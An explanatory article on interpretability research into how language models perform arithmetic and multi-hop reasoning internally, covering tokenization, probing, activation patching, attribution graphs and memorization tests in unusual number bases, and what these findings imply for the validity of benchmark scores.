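# How language models compute arithmetic and multi-hop answers internally, and what that says about benchmark scores

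## How a model can reach a right answer in different ways

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. They can add numbers, count, solve word problems and answer questions that chain several facts together. Interpretability researchers examine the activity inside these networks to find out how they produce their output. Their findings matter for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers and buyers use to compare models, because benchmarks usually score only the final answer, and a network can reach the same answer in quite different ways.

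Three systems could each answer 42 to the problem 17 + 25 in a different way. A lookup system stores the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and retrieves the one for 17 and 25. A rule-combining system instead uses partial rules. One rule is that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 ends in 2. Another is that a number near 17 plus a number near 25 is between 38 and 47. Only 42 fits both. A column adder uses the method children learn. It adds 7 + 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 1 + 2 + 1 to get 4 for the tens digit.

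All three systems could get full marks on a short test of two-digit sums. For 4817 + 2625, the lookup system has no entry, and a table of all pairs of four-digit numbers would need 81 million entries. The rule-combining system still gets the final 2. But if its estimate of the sum is proportionally no more precise than before, it can only place the answer between about 6,700 and 8,300, where about 160 numbers end in 2. The column adder repeats its routine for two more columns and gets 7442.

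Testing with longer numbers helps tell these systems apart, but it doesn't always show which method a system used. A rule-combining system with extra rules for the tens and hundreds digits would answer more of these problems correctly. A column adder that sometimes drops a carry would answer 32 to the original problem, which the lookup system gets right.

### From text to the next token

Real language models are harder to classify than these invented examples, because nobody designed their method of addition. Nearly all of them are transformers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the basic design in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The network takes in tokens (words, word fragments, numbers, punctuation marks) and outputs new tokens one at a time.

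The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which each layer of the network reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information from one position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process a single position, and they consist of many small units called neurons. Each neuron switches on more or less strongly depending on what it reads, and adds a fixed vector in proportion:

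MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aᵢ is the strength with which neuron i switches on for this input, and vᵢ is the vector that training has given it.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(token t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u), with the sum running over all tokens u

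Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to all other tokens combined by about 2.7, so many small increases in the logit for "42" can add up to a near-certain answer. A forward pass is one complete run of the model, from the input text to the prediction of the next token.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traces such a pass in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on prompts like "226 − 68 =". The first MLP layer processes the numbers and the operator at their own positions. A few attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) then copy information about them to the position of the equals sign, where MLP layers in the second half of the network raise the logit of the right answer. A simple classifier could read the answer from the residual stream only at that last position, starting about halfway through the layers. The prompts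 included no examples or written steps, and the researchers kept only problems that the model answered correctly.

### How numbers become tokens

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is fixed before training. Most tokenizers come from a compression procedure that gives frequent strings their own token, so a common word is usually one token and a rare word is several. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that this suits numerals poorly, since their meaning depends on each digit and its place. Developers have therefore adopted special rules for numbers, which differ between models. PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use one token per digit. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the newer Llama models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits.

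Tokenization changes the task of computing 17 + 25. With a Llama 3 tokenizer, 42 is a single token, so the model must produce it in one forward pass. Google's Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, so it needs one pass for the 4 and another for the 2. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that the two kinds of model learn completely different tasks in training, since a single-digit model can compute the remaining digits in later passes. That helps less in this sum, because the pass that produces the 4 must already account for the carry from 7 + 5, or it would produce a 3.

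Tokenization further complicates the addition of longer numbers. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module built into Llama 3.1 8B, reports that this model's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. In 4817 + 2625, 4817 becomes 481 and 7, 2625 becomes 262 and 5, and the model has to output the answer as 744 and then 2. Since 481 + 262 is 743, the model gets the first answer token right only if it has already accounted for the carry from 7 + 5. Numbers of unequal length are harder still. In 4817 + 625, the token 481 counts tens while the token 625 counts units, and nothing in the tokens themselves indicates the difference.

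*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested how much the direction of digit grouping matters by adding commas to the numbers in prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With a comma, 4,817 splits into 4 and 817, so the digits are grouped from the right. This markedly improved accuracy on the same sums. The accuracy gap between left-to-right and right-to-left grouping shrank in larger models, possibly because they can better compensate for the less helpful grouping. A low arithmetic score can therefore be as misleading as a high one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, concludes that arithmetic failures often reflect tokenization rather than a problem with quantitative reasoning.

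The tokenizer also affects what researchers find inside a model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two tokenizers in an experiment on six-digit addition, one that cuts numbers into three-digit pieces and one that makes most six-digit numbers single tokens. With the three-digit pieces, the model learned number representations from which a simple classifier could read the remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10 (the remainder for 10 is the final digit). It did not learn such representations with the other tokenizer. Nikankin and colleagues similarly caution that their analysis, which used models whose tokens can hold several digits, might lead to different conclusions in a single-digit model.

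### Answers given at once and answers after written steps

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, 32 in Llama3-8B, which limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces a token. Writing out steps eases this limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a later pass can read an intermediate result from the text instead of recomputing it. For 4817 + 2625, a model might write that 7 + 5 is 12, carry 1, then that 1 + 2 + 1 is 4, and so on through the columns. Each small sum still takes one or a few forward passes. The computation inside a pass therefore helps explain each step, but not why the steps come in a useful order.

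A model answers "at once" when it writes no reasoning first. It may still take several passes if the answer is several tokens long.

Most interpretability work on arithmetic studies answers given immediately, but current frontier models normally write out steps first. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace working through the task. By July 2026 such models were a standard part of new releases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had five or six settings for reasoning effort. Many models also use tools. Willison (2026) writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that coding agents, which are models that write and run programs, became reliable enough for everyday work in November 2025. Such an agent can compute a long sum by running code, and may then never use any addition mechanism in the network itself.

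In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning before the answer. They measured each model's time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. The time horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, though the uncertainty is wide (167 to 691 days). An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their steps, found a doubling every 182 days, and the two trends diverge after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, which they say accounts for most of the gains since then. They also acknowledge that some of their questions test recall, so the three-minute figure does not measure reasoning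 alone.

A mechanism found in a single pass therefore explains only part of what a current system can do, and a smaller part than it would have in 2023. That part is still not negligible if a single pass can now do work that takes a person three minutes.

### Memorization, heuristics and algorithms

The three imagined systems give working definitions. Memorization is a stored link between a particular question and its answer, so it doesn't help with other questions. A heuristic responds to a simple pattern in the input and favours answers that fit it. It applies to many questions but doesn't guarantee the right answer to any of them. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that activates for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. This helps the model compute 226 − 68 = 158, but doesn't distinguish 158 from other numbers in that range. An algorithm is a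 sequence of steps that gives the right answer for every input of the right kind.

Researchers reasonably disagree about how to separate these categories. Column addition relies on a memorized table of the hundred sums of two single digits. Taken strictly, "every input" also rules out any real network, since each has a maximum input length. Nikankin and colleagues place their model "somewhere in the middle" between algorithm and memorization and describe its method as a combination of many memorized rules, but one could fairly call a complete enough set of such rules an algorithm. The label matters less than what the mechanism implies about sums absent from the model's training data, because experiments can check that.

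Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses what looks like a memorized addition fact in different contexts, which makes its method hard to classify as either memorization or general computation. Lindsey and colleagues found a "lookup table feature" in the model, a learned unit that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same unit was active in text with no plus sign, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication, 1995, follows from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers swapped in the unit for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. A model can also use more than one route at once. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same study found both a two-step path through Texas and a shortcut that skipped it.

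### What a score is supposed to measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, distinguish a benchmark's named skill, which is the ability its makers set out to measure, from the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the named skill is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, which gives a correct answer the same score whether the model looked it up or calculated it.

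Construct validity is the extent to which a score supports the claim people base on it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes the idea from a 1955 psychology paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who held that it applies whenever a test is meant to measure something no one can observe directly. Lin stresses that validity is a property of how the scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. A perfect score on two-digit sums fully supports the claim that a model gets two-digit sums right, whatever method it uses, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the model can add.

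Bean and colleagues illustrate this problem with AIME, an American competition exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built only from them would not predict performance on larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence of construct validity. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities.

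One kind of support for such a claim is response-process evidence, which concerns how test-takers produce their answers and whether that fits the skill the test is meant to measure. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, trace its formal recognition to the 1999 edition of the American standards for educational and psychological testing, which suggest questioning test-takers about their strategies or recording their eye movements and response times. In one example they give, developers of a Massachusetts test for adult learners used response times to check whether people were guessing without reading the questions. Such studies are rare (1.8% of the papers in one review they cite). Zumbo, Maddox and Care report that assessment researchers still do not agree on what response-process data are.

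Lin describes a case in which the way a language model reached its answers changed what its score meant. Llama 2-70B beat both people and GPT-4 on a test of recognizing social blunders, in which the right answer was that the speaker had not known some crucial fact. The researchers then added stories in which the speaker did know, and the model failed because it attributed ignorance to characters almost regardless of the story. Besides changing the questions, researchers can record the activity inside a language model during a forward pass, and alter it to see whether the answer changes. Asking the model how it got its answer is less reliable because, as Lindsey and colleagues note, the reasoning a model writes down often misrepresents what happened inside it.

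## What counts as evidence that an internal step is used

Suppose a researcher claims that a model adds 17 and 25 by working out the carry from 7 + 5. This could mean that the carry is readable, so an observer can tell from the network's activity whether a sum has a carry. It could mean that the model uses the carry, so that changing the activity that represents it changes the answer as predicted, here from 42 to 32. Or it could mean that a particular set of components is sufficient, so that it still produces 42 when the rest of the network contributes nothing specific to this sum. Each claim needs its own kind of experiment, and often one is true when another is false.

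### Reading quantities from the activity

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. To look for the carry, they would run the model on many sums, record the residual stream at one layer and position, train the probe on some of the recordings, and test it on the rest. The probes that Nikankin and colleagues used to locate the answer in Llama3-8B took the vector at one position and returned a probability for each of 1,000 possible answers.

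The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector from an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own final conversion into logits. The resulting ranking of tokens is meaningful only if the intermediate layer represents things in the same coordinates as the last layer, which early layers often don't.

Both methods show that information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing studies catalogued much of this information between 2016 and 2019, and cautions that researchers still need to think about what its presence proves. The problem is especially serious in arithmetic because the quantities depend on each other. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 23 × 17 = 391. The product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines both the final digit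 of the answer (1) and the carry (2), so a probe for the final digit can succeed by reading the 21.

Kumar and colleagues looked for 108 quantities of this kind in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They recorded activity at the equals sign of two-digit additions and multiplications that the models answered correctly. In 89% of the combinations of model, layer and quantity, the average activity differed between values of the quantity by more than chance. They then also required a definite geometric shape in the activity, evidence that the shape belonged to that quantity and not to a related one, and a causal effect on the answer when they disturbed it. Only 46 of 1,330 cases met every criterion. The criteria were strict by design, and roughly two in five of the 1,330 cases passed the causal test regardless of the other criteria.

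A network may also not need a quantity that a probe can read from it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small models trained on nested brackets. At a closing bracket, attention in these models is sharply focused on the matching opening bracket. Nesting depth is well defined at the same position, but reading it with a probe doesn't show that the model needs it to find the match.

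When a model writes out its reasoning, a probe that decodes an answer partway through may be detecting the next candidate the model will write rather than its final answer. The model may later drop that candidate. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that the next candidate was a strong alternative explanation for what the probe decoded on two sets of tasks, but that the final answer was the better explanation on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Training a second probe on the next candidate at the same position is an easy way to check for this.

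### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in an earlier vector changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

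J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. To read a particular vector, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual conversion into token scores. The top of the resulting list shows the words that this activity disposes the model to write, now or later.

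The averaging matters because the derivatives from a single prompt mix up what the activity represents with how the model uses it on that prompt. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity representing Texas pushes the output towards "Austin", so the derivatives from that prompt alone might label the activity "Austin". Across a thousand unrelated prompts, the same activity would mostly make the word "Texas" more likely, so the averaged lens would label it "Texas".

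The basic J-lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It also describes an average tendency, so finding "Texas" in its output doesn't establish that the answer on this prompt depended on Texas. To test for that, the researchers also swap the components of the model's activity that correspond to two words and check what the model then writes.

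### Changing the activity

Activation patching tests use directly. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama3-8B on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and stored its activity. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =" and, at a single component, substituted the stored activity. If the component matters, the output should move away from 158 and towards 38. They measured the effect as

E = ½ × [ (P_after(r′) − P_before(r′)) / P_before(r′) + (P_before(r) − P_after(r)) / P_after(r) ]

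where r is the right answer to the prompt, r′ is the answer to the other prompt, and P_before and P_after are the model's probabilities before and after the substitution. Suppose the probability of the right answer falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of the alternative rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The alternative contributes 0.45 / 0.05 = 9 and the right answer contributes 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the effect is (9 + 3) / 2 = 6.

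One fraction divides by the alternative's starting probability, and the other divides by the right answer's final probability. Each fraction is therefore the factor by which a probability grew or shrank, minus one. The measure is useful for ranking components, but the effect can be large even when the model's answer doesn't change. If the alternative rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 and the right answer stayed at 0.8, the effect would be 49.5 and the model would still answer correctly.

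Researchers ablate a component by replacing its activity with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on questions about capital cities with two answer options. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin (the logit of the right option minus that of the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions left the margin unchanged, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model relied on, so the 27% drop is not good evidence that they hold information about capitals.

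Ablation can also show which of the features a probe relies on affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activity into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them, then by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of answers, against 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The gap was narrower, 12% against 8.5%, on statements not used in the ranking. The team also checked that the model still answered True or False every time, since an intervention that merely breaks the output is weak evidence about the features.

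Patching a whole component transfers all the information it holds, while distributed alignment search looks for the part that represents one variable. The researcher first writes down a candidate algorithm, such as column addition with a variable for the carry. An optimizer then searches for directions in the model's activity that behave like this variable when their values are exchanged between prompts. For example, 13 + 24 has a carry of 0, so putting its carry into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges after which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

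Because such a search optimizes for the match, it may find directions that control the output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Kumar and colleagues note that comparison with random directions, the usual control, does not rule this out.

### Testing whether the parts suffice

Patching can identify components that matter without showing that together they do the job. For this, Nikankin and colleagues kept their proposed circuit intact and replaced the activity of every other component with its average over all the arithmetic prompts. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

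F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. NL(c) is the value when only the circuit c runs normally, and NL(∅) is the value when every component is averaged. NL(M) is the value in the intact model, which is 1 on prompts the model answers correctly. If NL(∅) were 0.5 and NL(c) were 0.98, faithfulness would be (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96. Their circuit also scored 0.96, averaged over the four arithmetic operations.

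A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right, because whenever NL(c) is below 1, some other token has a higher logit than the right answer. The averaged components also still carry information common to all arithmetic prompts, such as that a number should come next, and the circuit is sufficient only when that information is present.

Scores of this kind also depend on how the researcher does the ablation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on a finding by Miller and colleagues that faithfulness measures are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method. It varies seven analytic choices and concludes that circuit-level evidence does not hold across them, even when every choice is defensible.

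### Attribution graphs

Patching and alignment search usually start from a guess about what to look for. Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant to produce those guesses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers begin by training a replacement for the model's MLP neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The replacement is made of features. Only a few are active at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the tokens that were easiest to predict.

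For a given prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that the copy's output matches the original's exactly, but the copy could still reach that output by a different mechanism.

The graph shows how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. A link's strength is the source feature's activity times a fixed weight, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming links. Since even a short prompt can produce millions of links, an algorithm prunes those with little influence on the answer. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand, such as those related to Texas.

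The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas question and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. We can't infer how common a mechanism is from a collection of successes, though a good graph can show that it operates on one prompt.

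The follow-up tests are also easier to pass than they look. To change an answer, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activity, or inject new ones at well above their typical strength. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture each mechanism only partly. A push that large may also put the network in a state it would never reach on ordinary text. The researchers also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. When attention is frozen, suppressing a feature will almost certainly weaken the features it links to directly, so the informative effects are those further along the chain. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output.

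Freezing attention leaves another gap, which matters especially for benchmarks. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph, the answer "B" traced back to a feature active on the correct option, but the graph did not show how the model chose 1945, which is what a multiple-choice test is supposed to measure.

### When several explanations fit

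More than one explanation can pass these tests equally well. Yavuz looked for such alternatives after a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B had correctly answered "Scar" to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*, but with 18 neurons removed it answered "Simba", the intermediate step. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change needs. He used three smaller models and similar questions, and selected 12 neurons per question. He gave these neurons the activity they had when the model answered only the first step, then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

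The full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and random neurons never did. But on the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each reverse the preference on their own. Activity copied from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin sharply, so part of the effect was just disruption.

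*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this by proving that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with the size of the network, so some very different ones will add up to nearly the same final vector. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, the small difference between those vectors doesn't change the output.

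Duplicate parts don't necessarily prevent us from telling whether a model adds or looks up the answer, because two groups of neurons may do the same work. But the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not functionally interchangeable, so redundancy can't fully explain why there were several. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a deeper ambiguity in small networks trained on toy tasks. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and several different algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy on the same network.

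Some of the ambiguity comes from the choice of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation always assumes a level of detail, and that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. One account of an addition circuit could describe carries and another could describe neurons, and both could be right. Two rival algorithms differ in more than description, because they can give different answers to longer sums.

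## Memorized sums: operand frequency and unfamiliar number bases

Rival accounts of how a model adds can also predict different answers, which researchers can check without looking inside the network. If a model has stored its sums, it should do better with numbers that were common in its training text. It should also fail in an unfamiliar number base, where the procedure for adding is the same but the stored answers are wrong. Researchers tested the first prediction in 2022 and the second in 2023, on models that are now old.

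### Frequent and rare operands

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J-6B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-Neo-1.3B because their training text, the Pile, was public. They counted how often each integer of up to six digits occurred in this 800-gigabyte collection of English documents. They then asked the models 5,000 multiplication questions, such as "What is 23 times 18?", and 5,000 addition questions, with a first operand below 100 and a second between 1 and 50. The prompts contained between 0 and 16 solved examples and no written steps.

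Their measure, the performance gap, compares common and rare first operands:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common operands than on the rarest. Its accuracy on the rarest therefore can't have been above 22.4%. On addition it got 88.2% right, and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so they were familiar to the model in the ordinary sense.

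The accuracy gap between common and rare quantities nearly always appeared, but not when GPT-J-6B converted decades to years, which only requires writing a zero after the number. With 16 examples, the model made this conversion perfectly but converted years to months correctly only 56.7% of the time, and its accuracy on years to months was 58.7 points higher for common quantities than for rare ones.

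Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the accuracy gap, which could also arise because the most frequent operands are easier to multiply by. The top tenth of the operands is only about ten numbers, probably including 1, 2 and 10, so a model that computed its answers but sometimes made mistakes would show a gap too. Comparing numbers of similar size is fairer. GPT-J-6B's accuracy on multiplications by 23 and by 24 differed by more than 20 points, although 24 also has more small factors, which may make its products easier.

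Frequency could affect how a model represents numbers as well as which answers it stores. A common number appears in more contexts during training, so the model may learn a more precise vector for it, which would help with any method of calculation. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that imprecise number vectors explain some of the arithmetic errors of open models, and that correcting the vectors raised accuracy. These findings alone do not show that rarity causes the imprecision.

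If stored answers were responsible, accuracy should depend on how often a particular pair of numbers occurs together, over and above how common each number is. When Razeghi and colleagues ranked the multiplications by pair, the gap was 79.3 points, barely more than the 77.6 for single operands. For addition it rose from 16.8 to 21.7. But common pairs mostly consist of common numbers, so these figures can't separate the two explanations. (Exposure in training also matters for questions that chain several facts, which a later section takes up.)

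### Addition in other bases

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept the addition procedure the same but changed the number base. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, and the digit 9 doesn't exist.

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9 it is 100. In base 9, the units column is 7 + 2, which is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 1 + 2 + 6, which is also nine, so we again write 0 and carry 1. We can check this by converting to base 10. The base-9 number 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9.

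The researchers tested versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 from the first half of 2023 on 1,000 two-digit sums in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. In the four unusual bases they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that added in base 10 anyway would score zero. They ran every model with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step".

A model might fail simply because it didn't understand what base 9 is. To check for this, the team asked for the number that follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 follows 18. Half of the 200 questions in each base required a carry and half did not. GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

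| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, no request for steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Sums, written steps requested | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Next-number check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 got three quarters of the base-9 sums wrong but failed the base-9 check only one time in ten, far too rarely to explain those errors. GPT-3.5 is an even clearer case in base 8, where it scored 96.5% on the check and 8.3% on the sums. Claude's base-9 results are harder to interpret, because it got almost no sums right but also failed more than half of the check.

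The selection of sums made the unusual bases somewhat harder. In bases 8 and 9, an answer can differ from the base-10 answer only if some column carries, whereas about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 need no carry. This can't account for much of GPT-4's drop in accuracy, because the model made no mistakes in base 10, with or without carries.

Familiarity seems to matter more than closeness to base 10. When the prompt didn't request steps, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues see this as resembling memorization. When they had GPT-4 write out its steps, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9 as the numbers grew from two digits to four. Wu and colleagues also attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorization. That explanation is doubtful if it means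 that the model stored whole sums, because a table of four-digit sums would be enormous. The same pattern would appear if the model added column by column and had much more practice doing so in base 10.

GPT-4's accuracy rose a great deal, to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8, when the prompt included 16 solved examples with their steps written out. Sixteen examples can't cover several thousand base-9 sums, so GPT-4 must have had a procedure it could adapt. Wu and colleagues place reasoning and reciting on a continuum, and they note that models which did well under the usual conditions mostly did better under the changed ones too.

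GPT-4's low base-9 scores show that it couldn't reliably transfer its skill to a new base on instruction alone. But failure in base 9 doesn't show that a model has memorized its base-10 sums. A column adder that always carries at ten follows a real algorithm, yet it would answer 89 to the example above and get every base-9 test sum wrong, as would a lookup table of base-10 sums. How much the failure matters for a benchmark depends on whether the benchmark claims to measure adding ordinary numbers or understanding place value.

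Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model can reach them without adding in base 9. It can convert both numbers to base 10, add them and convert the sum back, as in the check above.

### An ordinary sum with a correction

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, examined a model's internal computation while it added under a changed rule. Their prompts gave examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3, which is 7 under the same pattern. With 16 examples, Google's Gemma-2 9B followed the pattern on 86% of sums of small numbers when answering immediately.

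The researchers used a form of activation patching to find the attention heads responsible. Some heads act at the answer in each example, where they appear to detect that the number is not the expected one. Others act at the final equals sign, where they retrieve this information and together shift the answer up by one. For example, one head raises the logit of the next number up, while another lowers the logit of the ordinary sum.

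The team then replaced the output of six of the heads at the final equals sign with their output on ordinary addition. Accuracy on the changed task fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. This is good evidence that Gemma-2 first works out the ordinary sum and corrects it in its late layers. The experiment doesn't show whether the ordinary sum comes from memory or from calculation.

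The same six heads also turned out to matter for two-digit addition in base 8, which Gemma-2 had to infer from 32 solved examples. Ye and colleagues suggest that it again starts from the base-10 sum. There are then three cases:

- If the units add up to 7 or less, the base-10 answer is already right, as in 60 + 16 = 76. Gemma-2 correctly left 93 of 100 such answers alone.
- If they add up to 8 or 9, both digits must change. For 13 + 35, the base-10 answer 48 must become 50. Gemma-2 made this correction in 16 of 100 cases.
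- If they add up to 10 or more, only the last digit must change. For 25 + 16, 41 must become 43. Gemma-2 managed this in 14 of 100 cases.

When the researchers replaced the output of the six heads, all 300 answers were plain base-10 sums.

A base-8 test made up mostly of the first kind of sum would therefore give Gemma-2 a high score for adding in base 10. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding such sums. The other two cases are a real example of a model that fails in an unfamiliar base although its base-10 addition works. (A Llama model also goes through base 10 when it answers questions about months, as the section on circular representations describes.)

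### Newer models with written steps

The 2023 scores are a poor guide to what later models can do. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) includes a small test with number puzzles in different bases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of them.

In a larger experiment, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, using numbers of one to ten digits. The models, from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families, had 1.5 to 120 billion parameters. The base-7 prompts included the rule for carrying and an instruction to write out the steps. Each model attempted every problem 32 times.

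Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems. One extra digit could make the problems much harder. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model left 6% of three-digit base-7 multiplications unsolved, but 74% of four-digit ones.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Luck can't explain the 98%, because two three-digit numbers in base 7 have almost 600 possible sums. The model could evidently do the procedure but seldom without a mistake, and a benchmark that allows one attempt would have recorded only the 8%. On base-7 multiplications of seven or more digits, the same model never succeeded. A low score on the first attempt can therefore mean that a skill is unreliable or that it is missing,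 and repeating the question helps to tell which.

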